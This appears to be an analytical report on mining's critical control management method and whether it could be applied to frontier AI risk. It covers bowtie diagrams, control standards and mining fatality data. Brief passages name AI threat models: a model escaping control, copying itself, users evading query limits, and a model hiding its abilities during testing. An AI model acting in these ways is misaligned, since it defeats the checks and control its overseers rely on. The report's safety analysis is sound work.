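# Critical control management from mining, applied to catastrophic risks from frontier AI

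## What is critical control management, and why consider it for AI?

Critical control management (CCM) is a method that mining companies use to prevent their worst accidents, such as underground explosions, fires and floods. It grew out of accident investigations, which usually found that the company had known the disaster could happen and had chosen a measure to prevent it, but that the measure was not working on the day. The main account of CCM is in guides from the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an industry body. Its *Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide* (2015) starts from the observation that in major incidents, in mining and in other industries, companies knew the risks but did not always put the controls into effect.

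In critical control management, a company identifies the events it must never allow and picks out the few controls that matter most for each. It writes down how well each control must perform, makes a named person responsible for it, and keeps checking it where the work happens. ICMM divides this process into nine steps.

### The terms, in one coal mine

Coal seams give off methane. When methane mixes with air in the right proportion, a spark can ignite it. In a tunnel, the blast travels as a shock wave that lifts coal dust off the floor, and the dust can then explode too.

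The methane is the **hazard**, something with the potential for harm, which in mining is usually a source of energy. It is present on every shift, usually without incident. The explosion is the unwanted event, and it is a **material unwanted event** if its possible consequences exceed the threshold the company has set for its highest level of attention. ICMM recommends defining this threshold by consequence because a person's estimate of how likely a rare event is may be badly wrong. It gives the example of lightning igniting methane underground, which is rare but foreseeable and potentially disastrous, and so counts as a material unwanted event.

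Each company sets its own threshold for a material unwanted event, and ICMM's documents are not quite consistent on where it should be. ICMM's *Critical Control Management Implementation Guide* (2015), a companion to the main guide, follows a fictional firm called East Coast Coal, which sets the threshold at three or more deaths in one event. That excludes a bulldozer overturning and killing its driver. Yet the main guide's list of typical material unwanted events includes accidents involving light vehicles and work at height, which mostly kill one person at a time. So in practice CCM covers both common fatal accidents and rare disasters, and success in preventing the common accidents is weak evidence that it prevents the disasters.

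A **control** is an act, object or system that itself prevents or mitigates the event and whose performance somebody can specify, observe, measure and audit. In many coal mines, a machine called a shearer runs along the coal face and cuts it with steel teeth called picks. Blunt picks rub against rock and throw sparks. Keeping the picks sharp is therefore a control, and so are the water sprays on the shearer's head.

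This definition excludes training, supervision and management plans, however useful they are. In its worked example, ICMM removes a "hazard management plan" because a plan may contain controls but is not itself a control. Inspections don't count either. When someone inspects a pressure relief valve, the valve is the control and the inspection only checks it.

Even so, East Coast Coal's working group comes up with more than sixty possible controls for fire and explosion, too many for anyone to watch closely. Critical control management therefore focuses on **critical controls**, those whose absence or failure would significantly raise the risk even if all the others worked. Sharp picks qualify because they act on the spark at its source and do not depend on the sprays that back them up.

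A **bowtie diagram** shows all this on one page. The explosion is in the middle, with its causes (friction at the shearer, coal that heats up by itself, spillage on a conveyor) on the left and its consequences, including loss of life and burnt-out equipment, on the right. Preventive controls are drawn between each cause and the explosion, and mitigating controls, such as firefighting equipment, between the explosion and its consequences. A reader can quickly see which cause has no preventive control. A control that appears in several places is a candidate for the critical list, though ICMM warns against entries as broad as "ventilation system", because nobody can tell whether a whole system is working without first specifying what each part has to do.

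**Verification** means checking how far a critical control meets its performance standard, the measurable level at which it must work. For the picks, the standard is a template of acceptable wear. Workers look over the picks before each shift, someone checks them against the template, and someone else reviews the inspection records every week. These checks matter even in a mine that has had no explosions because, as ICMM points out, a record without incidents is little evidence that each control works when controls overlap. A mine with blunt picks and good sprays may run for a long time before anything ignites.

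### From chemical plants to mines

Little of this was new in 2015. ICAO's *SRM Bowtie guidance*, from the United Nations' aviation agency, traces the idea of barriers to the 1950s, when safety specialists saw an accident as an unwanted release of energy and tried to put several barriers in its way. The bowtie came from the chemical industry in the 1970s. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* credits David Gill of the chemical company ICI and cites ICI course notes from 1979 as the earliest accepted mention. The method is probably a little older, since IChemE's *ICI leadership in process safety in Australia 1976 to 1996* records a colleague's memory of Gill presenting it on a course in 1975. According to CAA's *Where did bowtie come from*, a page by the British aviation regulator, it combined two existing tools: the fault tree, which works backwards from an event to its causes,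 and the event tree, which works forwards to its outcomes.

The diagram spread widely only after 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. According to TUHH's *Bow tie* (2019), a summary from Hamburg University of Technology, Shell adopted it in the early 1990s and the rest of the oil and gas industry soon followed. British offshore regulations of 1992 and 1995 introduced "safety-critical elements" and required a process for examining their condition and performance. ICMM likens these elements to its critical controls, and they are a closer precursor to CCM than the bowtie is, because the regulations required them to be checked.

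By then, lost-time injury rates had fallen at many mining companies, masking continued fatal accidents and rarer disasters. A character in ICMM's case study observes that nobody judges an airline's safety by its baggage handlers' back injuries. Mining companies began to investigate incidents that could have killed someone, whether or not anyone died. They repeatedly found controls that were ineffective or performing below standard, according to Engineering News' *Critical control management assisting in reducing health and safety risks at mines*.

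ICMM published its guide in April 2015 and the companion volume later. In the companion, ICMM acknowledged that mining had little experience of the approach and that much of the advice came from other industries. In the retrospective *Preventing Unwanted Events*, Wilkinson, a consultant who helped develop the guidance, dates the prominence of "critical controls" to these two documents.

On 28 April 2026 ICMM replaced the pair with a single revised edition, which draws on ten years of use by its members. In *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety*, Nkomfe (2026) reports that it has firmer criteria for identifying, implementing and verifying critical controls, and more on leadership and involving frontline workers. Trade press coverage, including *ICMM unveils updated safety framework for global mining operations* (2026), also lists maturity assessments as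 new, but the 2015 guide already had a chart in its appendix that companies could use to rate their own maturity. ICMM seems to have kept the core of the method and tried to get companies to carry it out properly.

### Why anyone would try it on AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The catastrophes people fear from it are far larger than a mine explosion. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) consider harm on the scale of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the same scale. Several million deaths is roughly a million times East Coast Coal's threshold.

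Such an outcome could arise in quite different ways. A terrorist might use a model to make a pathogen. A model might pursue goals its developers never intended, gather resources and escape human control. Or competition might push companies to cut corners on safety, and nobody could later identify a single decision as the cause.

For AI, the term "hazard" has to cover a model's capabilities, such as knowledge of how to culture a dangerous virus, rather than a source of energy. Like methane in a mine, such a capability is always present and usually does no harm. But mine operators want to get rid of methane, whereas the knowledge that makes a model dangerous in biology overlaps with the knowledge that makes it worth paying for.

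Several AI companies already publish a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for testing their most capable models and for the safeguards those models require. ("Safeguard" here means any measure meant to reduce risk from an AI model, whether or not it would pass the mining test for a control.) *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found consistent gaps across almost all of these frameworks in identifying risks, deciding what level of risk is acceptable and developing mitigations. CCM should therefore be judged by whether it would improve on what the companies already have.

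There is a decent case for applying critical control management (CCM) to AI. A company can promise a safeguard without saying how well it must work, who checks it, or how badly it must perform before the company takes the model offline. CCM requires the company to specify all three. It also suits organisations that already have long safety documents. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM) is scathing about fifty-page hazard plans that end up as "shelf ware".

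The case against using CCM for AI starts from the assumptions on which ICMM says CCM rests. The first two in the companion guide are that the industry already knows most of its material unwanted events and the controls for them, and that most serious events come from failing to implement known controls. Miners learned what ignites methane from a long history of ignitions, and AI has no such history. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls the evidence that AI controls work "severely limited" and notes that some controls have no sustained record of use in real conditions. If the main problem with AI is that nobody yet knows which safeguards work, a method for reliably implementing known safeguards addresses a lesser problem.

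Both kinds of problem probably exist in frontier AI. A filter that someone switched off and forgot about is the kind of failure that happens in mining, and CCM is designed to catch it. A model that hides its abilities during testing is a different problem because the check itself gives a false result.

### Bowties for AI so far

AI safety work has adopted CCM's bowtie diagram more than any other part of the method. Koessler and Schuett credit an early AI bowtie to Chin, who drew it in a 2022 forum post, *Embedding safety in ML development*. The hazard in Chin's diagram is misalignment, meaning that a model's goals differ from what people want. The barriers include confining the model, deciding not to deploy it, and having an off switch, and Chin explains how most of them might fail.

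Koessler and Schuett then recommended the technique to AI companies, as one of ten they reviewed from other industries, and sketched two examples. Chin also contributed to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of risk measures that includes a bowtie for bioweapons. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a bowtie for loss of control.

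| Source | Event in the middle | Preventive side | Mitigating side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and Schuett | A model copies itself during or just after training | Cutting the system off from outside networks; requiring several people to approve access | Automatic detection of copies; access controls; incident response plans |
| Koessler and Schuett | Users get round limits on how much they can query a model | Authentication; limits per network address and per device | Alerts for abnormal use; human review; account suspension |
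| Gipiškis and colleagues | An AI provides information on making dangerous bioweapons | Filtering training data; red teaming | Customer identity checks; censoring of outputs |
| *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* | Humans lose effective control over a powerful AI agent | Red teaming; limits on computing power; tools for interpreting the model's workings | International shutdown protocols; human oversight; planned incident response |

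These are illustrations rather than finished safety cases, but they show what happens when people draw a bowtie without the mining definitions. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, appears twice as a preventive barrier. By ICMM's test it is an inspection, like one that finds a blunt pick but does not sharpen it. Chin noted in 2022 that tests for power-seeking behaviour likewise identify a danger without stopping it. Incident response plans have the same weakness as the mine's emergency response plan, which ICMM judged too general to be critical until someone specifies which part of it controls the risk.

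The bioweapon example has a more serious flaw. Identity checks and output filters both act before the model releases any information, so they belong mainly on the preventive side. Moving them there leaves almost nothing on the right-hand side, except customer records that might help trace a culprit. The original layout therefore obscures how little the AI company can do to mitigate harm once the information is out.

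Koessler and Schuett acknowledged that the technique has limits. A bowtie assumes that causes lead linearly to effects and ignores how they interact, so it is poorly suited to risks like a race between companies. It tends to record what people already know, and a good one could also guide an attacker. They recommended it anyway, mainly because it is simple and takes few resources to try. Developers can evidently use it. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), people who build AI agents chose a risk they had tried to reduce, drew its bowtie, and described what made each control hard to apply and what they had given up to use it.

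In CCM, though, the bowtie is part of the third of nine steps. None of these proposals goes on to choose a few critical controls, give each a measurable standard and an owner, and set the level of performance at which work must stop. Published work that does this for AI under the name of CCM is hard to find and may not exist, although a company could be doing something similar in private. Ziosi and colleagues list the effectiveness of AI controls as an open problem, and they want safety engineers from other industries to be among those working on it.

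## How does the method work, step by step?

Six of ICMM's nine steps are planning, which a company with several similar mines can do once at head office. The other three take place at each mine.

| Step | What the company has at the end of it |
|---|---|
| 1. Plan the process | A project plan with the scope, people, timescales and criteria for the later steps |
| 2. Identify material unwanted events | A list of the events that qualify, with a description of each |
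| 3. Identify controls | A bowtie diagram for each event, with existing and possible new controls |
| 4. Select the critical controls | A short list for each event |
| 5. Define performance and reporting | An objective, a performance standard, a set of checks and a trigger for each critical control |
| 6. Assign accountability | A named owner for every event, critical control and check |
| 7. Adapt the plan to the site | A version that fits the particular mine |
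| 8. Verify and report | Regular reports on the state of each critical control |
| 9. Respond to poor performance | Investigations, and changes to the control or its standard |

Companies return to earlier steps when they find problems with the plan. If conditions at a mine differ from what head office assumed, staff there send the plan back for changes. An investigation in step 9 may also turn up an event that nobody had listed, in which case the company goes back to step 2.

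Step 1 is slower and more expensive than it looks. The company has to decide how it will judge events and controls, appoint a full-time project manager and get the board to agree to the plan. ICMM warns against giving the work to people who already have other jobs. Its fictional example firm, East Coast Coal, allows 36 months for a pilot covering just one site and two events. An AI company may replace its best model several times in that period, so it would need either a much quicker process or controls that carry over from one model to the next.

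### Choosing events by severity

A common way to rank risks is to multiply how bad an event would be by how likely it is. Suppose a mine has a vehicle accident that kills one person about every ten years, or 0.1 deaths a year. Its staff also estimate a one in a thousand chance each year of an explosion that could kill thirty people, or 0.03 deaths a year, so they rank the explosion below the vehicle accident. If the true chance is one in a hundred, the figure is 0.3 deaths a year and the explosion should have ranked first. The staff could not tell from experience which estimate was right, because the mine would probably go thirty years without an explosion in either case.

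ICMM avoids this by recommending that companies judge risks by their maximum foreseeable loss. When companies work out the consequences for the bowtie, they usually assume there are no controls. Otherwise, a well-controlled explosion risk would look minor, rank lower and lose the attention that kept it well controlled.

The word "foreseeable" still requires a judgment about likelihood, because somebody has to decide which events are credible enough to list. ICMM advises looking at the history of the site, the company and the whole industry. If an event has never happened anywhere, people can judge its credibility only by argument.

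A severe event can develop slowly. East Coast Coal's separate health criterion covers repeated exposure to a contaminant above the occupational exposure level, if it could kill or seriously impair workers. This includes diesel exhaust, whose particles get past the body's defences and lodge in the lungs. ICMM cites the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classed the particles as carcinogenic in 2012, and a US government study of more than 12,000 miners that found a higher risk of lung cancer.

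The company first considers whether a redesign would eliminate the event. If not, it writes a short description of what could cause it, where in the mine it could happen and what the consequences would be.

### What counts as a control

In step 3, the company lists every measure that might help and asks three questions about each, based on the definition of a control: whether it is an act, object or system, whether it prevents or mitigates the event, and whether its performance can be specified and checked. If any answer is no, the company excludes the measure.

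Much mine safety paperwork, including management plans, fails the question about prevention. A risk assessment may help someone identify a control, and programmes that track workers' behaviour may show how well controls are working, but none of these directly prevents a spark from igniting methane.

ICMM suggests leaving training off the bowtie for a more practical reason. Nearly every control needs competent people to run, inspect or maintain it, so training would have to appear almost everywhere. ICMM suggests adding a note to explain the omission.

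Procedures are harder to classify. ICMM says that procedures and rules are not controls, but its definition of a control includes "systems", and the strongest kind of system in its guide includes a documented procedure. These statements are consistent if the control is what people do and the procedure only describes it. For example, the act of locking off a machine's power before repairing it is a control, but the written instruction to do so isn't.

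Some measures can be a control or a check on other controls, depending on how people use them. In ICMM's bowtie for diesel exhaust, medical examinations monitor whether the preventive controls are working. They also count as a control if the company uses the results to make the illness less severe.

### How strong a control has to be

A measure can pass this test and still be too weak for the event. The guide includes a sample scale from two mining companies, BHP Billiton and MMG, that rates controls from 1 to 6 and compares the rating with seven grades of severity.

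| Type of control | What it depends on | Possible levels | Levels suitable for a material unwanted event |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-based | The skill, experience and judgement of individuals | 1 to 3 | None |
| System-based | People following a set practice, with management review | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Engineered | Equipment or software that acts automatically | 4 to 6 | 5 and 6 |

People-based controls rate lowest because their reliability can vary over time. A system-based control reaches level 5 only if it has a documented procedure, set limits on who may do what, trained operators whom the company periodically reassesses, a defined and verified result, and strict rules for making changes. Engineered controls at the top levels need preventive maintenance and an alarm that goes off automatically if the control fails.

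The company then colours each control green, yellow or red according to whether its level matches the severity of the event. As a rough guide, ICMM treats a risk as tolerable when every cause has at least one green control.

On this scale, the sharp picks on East Coast Coal's shearer probably belong in the system-based row because, although they are steel, they stay sharp because workers inspect and replace them. Automated software counts as engineered, so a filter on an AI model's outputs would too. It would be harder to show that the filter performs at a repeatable level and to build an alarm that goes off when it misses something.

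ICMM calls this a scale of adequacy, although its levels mostly express reliability. CAA's *Evaluating using control effectiveness* keeps the two apart and multiplies them:

Effectiveness = Adequacy × Reliability

Adequacy here means how well the design suits the threat. A handheld extinguisher may be fine for a small fire in an aircraft galley but is of little use against a large fuel fire, even if it works every time. The mining scale has no separate term for adequacy. ICMM relies instead on a general review of whether each control is appropriate for its cause.

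### Choosing the critical few

In step 4, the company narrows its list of controls to the critical ones. Besides applying the definition of a critical control, the company should, ICMM suggests, consider whether each control deals with several causes or consequences and whether another control backs it up.

ICMM also says that a control may not be a critical control, however important it is, if nobody can say clearly what performance it needs or how to check it. This keeps vague promises off the list, but it also excludes important measures that cannot be checked, even though the company still depends on them. That could be a serious problem for AI, where some of the safeguards people most hope for, such as training a model to have good aims, are among the hardest to check.

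Companies can also use a decision tree from BHP Billiton. East Coast Coal takes its sharp picks through it like this:

1. Does the control prevent, detect or mitigate a material risk? Yes, because sharp picks prevent the friction that can start a fire.
2. Does it prevent the event from starting? Yes. (A control that does not can still stay in the running if it prevents or detects escalation.)
3. Is it the only barrier? No, because there are water sprays on the shearer head.
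4. Is it effective for multiple risks? No, the picks have no other safety purpose.
5. Is it independent? Yes, so it is a critical control.

The working group debated the last question vigorously. One member argued that no two controls at a site are fully independent, since the same management system runs them all. The group saw merit in this but chose a narrower meaning of independence. It counted the sprays and the sharp picks as independent enough because the sprays work whether or not the picks are sharp.

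On the narrow meaning, the sprays should pass the tree's tests as easily as the picks do, and so should a lot of other equipment that works on its own. The tree therefore shortens a list of sixty controls less than it appears to. The dissenting member had also identified a real danger, that a manager who cuts the maintenance budget could end up with blunt picks and blocked sprays at the same time. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several controls at once. The tree as East Coast Coal uses it would not reveal this kind of failure.

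ICMM accepts that there is no one right answer to which controls are critical. In practice, a group of experienced people decides by discussion. In *What Do Incidents Tell Us About Critical Controls?*, a paper for the 2026 World Mining Congress, Hassall objects that this makes the choice largely subjective. Guidance sometimes tells companies to use evidence but rarely explains how, whereas other high-risk industries have for decades used measured probabilities that a control will fail when needed. Hassall, who works at the University of Queensland, is a critic from inside the field. ICMM adapted its three-question test from a 2015 report by Hassall and three colleagues.

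Hassall proposes starting from accident reports. An analyst takes the bowtie for a type of accident, goes through each report, and marks every control as present and effective, present but ineffective, or absent. Adding up the marks shows which failures recur. For near misses that could have killed someone, the analyst also separates the cases where a control prevented a death from those where luck did. In US reports on vehicle accidents at surface mines, the failure of three controls contributed to about 60% of the deaths.

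That figure is useful, but it doesn't give the chance that any of those controls will fail. Calculating that chance would also require counting the times the control was needed and worked, and most of those go unreported. Hassall acknowledges that an analyst who looked only at deaths could miss a control that works. Australian mines, for example, are strict about parking vehicles so that they cannot roll away, and runaway vehicles there typically kill nobody. Many investigations also look for a "root cause" and don't record which controls held. Hassall therefore wants accident data to inform the judgement of local experts rather than replace it, and would add the results of routine checks and emergency drills.

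An AI company would have few accident reports to start from, so for now it would probably choose its critical controls in much the way Hassall criticises.

### One control in full

In step 5 the company writes down what each critical control has to achieve and how to tell whether it does. ICMM's fullest example is the enclosed cab on mining vehicles, which protects the operator from diesel particulates.

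| Part of the specification | What it contains for the enclosed cab |
|---|---|
| Objective | Keep particulates in the cab well below the occupational exposure limit |
| Performance standard | Air pressure in the cab high enough to keep particulates out; an indicator that sounds an alarm if pressure drops below a critical level; an intake filter more than 99% efficient |
| Supporting activities | Scheduled maintenance and calibration of the indicator; a look at the filter housing before each shift; a filter inspection every 500 hours; a new filter every 1,000 hours |
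| Verification | Reviews of the maintenance and calibration records, the alarm log and the action people took, the pre-shift inspections, the 500-hour inspections and the 1,000-hour filter changes |
| Target | 100% of inspections and tests are satisfactory, or staff make the repair before the truck goes back to work |
| Trigger | 5% of inspections and tests find a ventilation fault that staff cannot fix, or do not fix before the truck goes back to work |

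The specification separates maintaining the control from checking it. For example, changing the filter keeps the cab working, and a manager reviews the record of filter changes to find out whether anyone is making them.

A mine that carries out 200 of these inspections and tests in a month meets the target only if it sends no truck back to work with a fault. The trigger is ten such trucks. With one to nine, the control is below target, but the company has not committed to any particular action. The company must also choose the counting period and the response to the trigger, for which ICMM lists shutdown, a review of the control and an investigation as possibilities.

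Some tolerance is reasonable for diesel particulates, because the harm builds up over years and one bad shift adds little. For a control against an explosion, even one unresolved fault may be unacceptable. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide for controls against sudden disasters.

The checks also have a weakness, because all five only examine records and none measures the air the operator breathes. If a door seal leaks and the pressure indicator is badly calibrated, the records could be in order while the operator inhales exhaust. Workplace hygiene monitoring might catch this, but it is elsewhere on ICMM's bowtie and not part of the cab's specification.

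In step 6 the company gives each part of this to a particular person.

| Owner | Who it is in the example | What that person does |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the event | Underground mine manager | Reviews reports from the control owners every month and decides what to do |
| Owner of the critical control | Underground mine maintenance superintendent | Reviews the results of the checks every week and sends a summary to the mine manager |
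| Owner of the check | Maintenance supervisor | Compares the records with the standard, starts any action needed and reports to the superintendent every week |

ICMM gives the weekly and monthly timings only as examples, but it is firmer that the owners of the event and of the critical control should be line managers, who run the operation, rather than safety staff. Line managers have the authority to take a truck out of service, but they are also responsible for output, which gives them a reason to delay. The reporting chain partly offsets this, because a superintendent who ignores a fault has to leave it out of a summary for the mine manager, and the supervisor below also knows about it.

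### Checking and responding at the mine

In step 7 each mine adjusts the head-office plan to its own conditions. It may change the definition of a critical control, the performance standard or the checks, and it sends its version to head office before making it final. In step 8 the checks begin. ICMM suggests reporting the results with traffic-light ratings, so that a manager can quickly see where a control has fallen short.

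When a control performs below its trigger, the company must act, and its response can range from an investigation to an order to stop work immediately. In step 9, investigators find out which control failed and why. They then look at whether it was designed for that situation, whether the people running it understood it, and whether the checks could have revealed the fault beforehand. The company may tighten the standard, change the checks, replace the control, or take it off the critical list.

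To measure whether the whole programme is working, ICMM recommends tracking how well each critical control performs in its checks and how many near misses could have become disasters. Disasters are too rare to show a trend, and near misses show one only if staff keep reporting them as readily as before.

Many mines also have trigger action response plans, which set out what people will do at each level of deviation from normal, so that they choose the response before a production target is at stake. For the enclosed cab, such a plan might have the supervisor ground any truck with an unresolved fault, the superintendent start an investigation when faults reach 2% of inspections, and the mine manager stop the fleet at 5%. Only the 5% figure comes from ICMM's example; the rest is an illustration. *Guidance for a Hazard Management System for Mines*, from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation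 & Employment, has a sample plan in an appendix.

East Coast Coal treats these plans like any other plan, so only a specific action in one is likely to count as critical.

### Official guidance and the 2026 edition

Australian regulators have added critical controls to the principal hazard management plans (PHMPs) that mines already had to write. In New South Wales, the Department of Regional NSW's *Preparing a principal hazard management plan* (2022) has covered critical controls and performance standards since at least its January 2020 rewrite. Queensland's equivalent for coal mines is guidance note QGN35, *The Integration of Critical Controls into PHMPs for Coal Mines in Queensland*, which a presentation from AusIMM, the Australasian mining institute, dates to May 2025.

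QGN35 is a guidance note, which has less force than a "recognised standard" in Queensland. Business Queensland's *Recognised standards, guidelines and guidance notes* describes guidance notes as help for operators in meeting their obligations. A coal mine that departs from a recognised standard must be able to show that its own method is at least equivalent. Hassall mentions QGN35 and finds that companies still struggle to choose their critical controls.

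ICMM announced in July 2025 that it was revising its guidance in response to a third consecutive year of rising deaths among its members (Engineering News, *ICMM reports third consecutive year of increased fatalities among member companies*). According to Hassall, the aims included clarifying roles, decisions about what counts as a control, and what a performance standard should contain.

Press reports on the April 2026 edition fit those aims. Nkomfe describes stronger guidance on governance and accountability, and an effort to get safety, health, operational and technical staff working to the same plan. *ICMM unveils updated safety framework for global mining operations* reports that the edition also includes case studies from member companies and fuller advice on resources, training and monitoring.

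The 2015 companion guide already had a basic readiness check, in which a company considered whether it had trained project managers, agreed terminology, support from senior leaders and a realistic timetable, though both reports present such checks as new. Neither report mentions changes to the nine steps or a method for choosing critical controls by how often they fail.

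## Has it reduced deaths in mining?

Workers at the world's largest mining companies are less likely to die on the job than they were in 2012. CCM may be part of the reason, but the evidence for that is weak, and there is almost none on whether it prevents rare disasters.

Most of the numbers come from ICMM, whose members make up about a third of the industry. ICMM's *Safety Performance Report* (2023) covers the years up to 2022. Engineering News reported the number of deaths in 2023, and Mining Weekly's *ICMM calls for further action as fatalities among members remain relatively high* (2026) and CIM Magazine cover 2024 and 2025. The fatality frequency rate is the number of deaths per million hours worked. The injury rate is the number of "recordable" injuries, roughly those that need more than first aid, per million hours worked.

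| Year | Deaths | Fatality frequency rate | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 90 | 0.033 | 5.07 |
| 2013 | 91 | 0.035 | 4.52 |
| 2014 | 56 | 0.024 | 4.50 |
| 2015 | 60 | 0.027 | 4.70 |
| 2016 | 63 | 0.032 | 4.26 |
| 2017 | 50 | 0.026 | 3.94 |
| 2018 | 50 | 0.022 | 3.41 |
| 2019 | 287 (37 without Brumadinho) | 0.118 (0.015) | 3.20 |
| 2020 | 44 | 0.018 | 2.94 |
| 2021 | 45 | 0.018 | 2.90 |
| 2022 | 33 | 0.012 | 2.66 |
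| 2023 | 36 | – | – |
| 2024 | 43 | 0.015 | – |
| 2025 | 39 | 0.014 | 2.21 |

The 2019 total includes 250 workers who died when a dam collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil.

The sharpest fall in deaths, from 91 in 2013 to 56 in 2014, came too early for ICMM's guide to have caused it, since the guide came out in 2015. The fatality rate then rose again, and in 2018 it was only slightly below its 2014 level. This doesn't rule out an effect. Some members already had their own versions of the method, and the fictional coal company ICMM uses as an example allows three years for a pilot at one site, so any benefit from the guide might not appear until 2018 or later. The rate was lower from 2020 onwards.

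Deaths fell in 2022 and then rose in each of the next two years, but stayed below the 2021 total. ICMM describes deaths as generally increasing since 2021, but the rise starts from the low point in 2022. Engineering News' headline about a third consecutive annual increase is wrong for the same reason. The recent totals, including the 42 deaths ICMM first reported for 2024, may still change. ICMM raised its 2021 figure from 43 to 45 after two people hurt that year died in 2022.

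### Deaths and injuries

The injury rate in 2025 was the lowest ICMM has recorded and less than half the 2012 rate. If CCM were the main cause of the improvement, deaths should have fallen faster than injuries.

Among ICMM members, the injury rate fell by 51% and the fatality rate by about 42% between 2014, the last full year before the guide, and 2025. The gap is small enough to be noise, and changes in ICMM's membership probably explain some of it. The Brazilian company Vale, which entered the data in 2018, accounted for 16% of all hours worked in 2022 and had a very low injury rate. Without Vale, the members' injury rate that year would have been 2.96 instead of 2.66, while the fatality rate would have barely changed. Even allowing for this, there is no sign that deaths fell faster than injuries. The pattern looks more like a general improvement in safety than the effect of a method aimed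 at fatal accidents.

Across companies, too, ICMM found no consistent correlation between its members' injury rates and fatality rates in 2022 or 2025. In 2022 the aluminium producer Alcoa had 6.33 injuries per million hours and no deaths, whereas the gold miner Barrick had 1.30 injuries per million hours and five deaths. Of the 14 members with no deaths in 2025, five had above-average injury rates. *Five workers die at Implats yet injuries fall* (Lazenby, 2026) reported that five workers died at the South African company Impala Platinum in the quarter to 30 September 2026, even though injuries were down overall.

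One year's data is a poor test of this because most companies have so few deaths. At the members' average rate, a company of Alcoa's size would expect about 0.8 deaths a year, so it would often have none whether or not it was good at preventing them. That noise could easily hide a weak relationship. Still, the numbers don't support treating a falling injury rate as proof that a company has its fatal risks under control. That is a reason to give fatal risks separate attention, but it doesn't show that CCM works.

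### Companies that credit the method

Rio Tinto said in its annual report for 2022 that it had gone four years without a death. It called critical risk management, its version of the method, its "primary fatality elimination tool". The gold miner Newmont also reported four years without a death, and credited a programme that identifies which critical controls must be in place before work starts.

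People at Rio Tinto worked 181 million hours in 2022. At the average fatality rate for ICMM members that year, about nine people would have died over four years of that length, and the chance of having no deaths by luck would be well under one in a thousand. People at Newmont worked 72 million hours, so about 3.5 deaths would be expected over four years, and the chance of having none by luck would be about 3%.

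The average rate isn't a fair benchmark for Rio Tinto, though. Much of its work is in Australia, and many of its mines are open pits. Only two of the members' 33 deaths in 2022 occurred in open pits. At the 2022 rate for Oceania, which was half the overall average, Rio Tinto would be expected to have between four and five deaths in four years, and the chance of having none would be about 1%. That still suggests Rio Tinto was doing something right, but it is much less remarkable for a company that stands out as one of the best of 26.

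Fatality-free years are also common, and they don't show that a company has solved the problem. Thirteen of ICMM's 26 members had no deaths in 2022, but chance alone would have left about eleven without a death if every member had run exactly the same risk for each hour worked.

Rio Tinto's injury rate improved again in 2023, but the company continued to see serious incidents that exposed people to potentially fatal events, according to Resources Review's *Health and safety remains bane of minerals sector*. Falling objects, falls from height and vehicles accounted for 58% of these incidents. It is hard to tell from these figures how many of the people exposed survived because a control worked and how many were lucky.

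The most direct research on the method comes from the construction industry. Selleck and Cattani (2019), in *Preventing fatalities in the construction industry*, argued that builders should borrow critical controls from mining and oil and gas, where such methods "appear to have contributed" to reducing deaths. Selleck then developed a version for construction projects and studied its effects in doctoral research completed in 2023. Hazard reports became 8% more frequent (p = 0.05). In organisations already mature in safety, high potential incidents, which could have killed someone, fell by 80% (p = 0.005).

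A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this strong if the programme had no effect. The 8% increase is therefore borderline, and it partly reflects activity, since people sent out to check controls will find more hazards. The 80% fall is much more interesting because better reporting would normally raise the number of recorded incidents, so a large fall at the same time is hard to explain by under-reporting. However, the organisations were already good at safety, and Selleck found that the benefits depended on full support from senior leaders. The result also concerns construction accidents, which typically kill one person at a time.

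### Other explanations

Nobody has compared ICMM's members with a matched group of companies that did not use CCM. American mines as a whole are a rough substitute for such a group. Their death rate, published by the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), fell by 15% between the 2019 and 2025 fiscal years, from 0.0119 to 0.0101 deaths per 200,000 hours worked. Over the same period, the rate for ICMM's members fell by about 8%, excluding Brumadinho. Both changes are small enough to be chance, and the groups overlap because some ICMM members have American mines. But the comparison gives no reason to think ICMM's members have improved faster than other companies in recent years.

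Many other things changed at the same time. ICMM has a separate programme to make vehicles safer, for example with sensors that warn drivers of a collision. Daily Maverick attributes the long decline in South African mining deaths to technology, tighter regulation, union activism and mechanisation, among other factors. South Africa's mines are deep and the rock is under great stress, and companies there also adopted better netting and bolts to hold up tunnel roofs. A company might well select such controls through CCM, so it is difficult to separate the method's effect from that of the equipment.

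It is also easy to credit prevention work too soon when deaths drop. ICMM's members had eight deaths from falls of ground in 2021 and one in 2022, and ICMM linked the drop to sustained prevention work in South Africa. But there were five such deaths in 2024 and ten in 2025. Oceania had one of the lowest fatality rates of any region in 2022, at 0.006, but the highest by 2025, at 0.020, according to OGN News' *High-tech mining operations fail to stop deadly critical breakdowns*.

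The group of companies in the data has changed too. Engineering News' *Fatalities at ICMM member companies decrease again* reported that hours worked rose by 16% in 2018 because Vale and three other companies were added. Any trend that spans that year partly compares different companies.

The companies also report their own figures, and they don't all count the same way. The Swedish company Boliden includes every injury that leads to time off, although it estimates that only 15% of these needed more than first aid. Chile's state copper company, Codelco, leaves out people doing work-related activities off site. This mostly affects the injury rate, because deaths are harder to miss or reclassify than injuries, but a company still has to decide which deaths to include.

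Deaths may show that companies are applying CCM badly, as its defenders can fairly argue. CIM Magazine reports that in most of the fatal incidents in 2025, the main failure was a control that people carried out ineffectively. But if companies that adopt CCM still can't get known controls to work, that counts against both the method and the companies.

### How much could be chance

ICMM's members had 28 fatal incidents in 2025. Two were disasters that killed 13 people in total, and the other 26 killed one person each. Mining Weekly reports that the number of fatal incidents fell 24% from 2024, so there must have been about 37 that year.

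If accidents happen independently, the number in a year varies by chance with a standard deviation of roughly its square root. For the difference between two years, the variances add:

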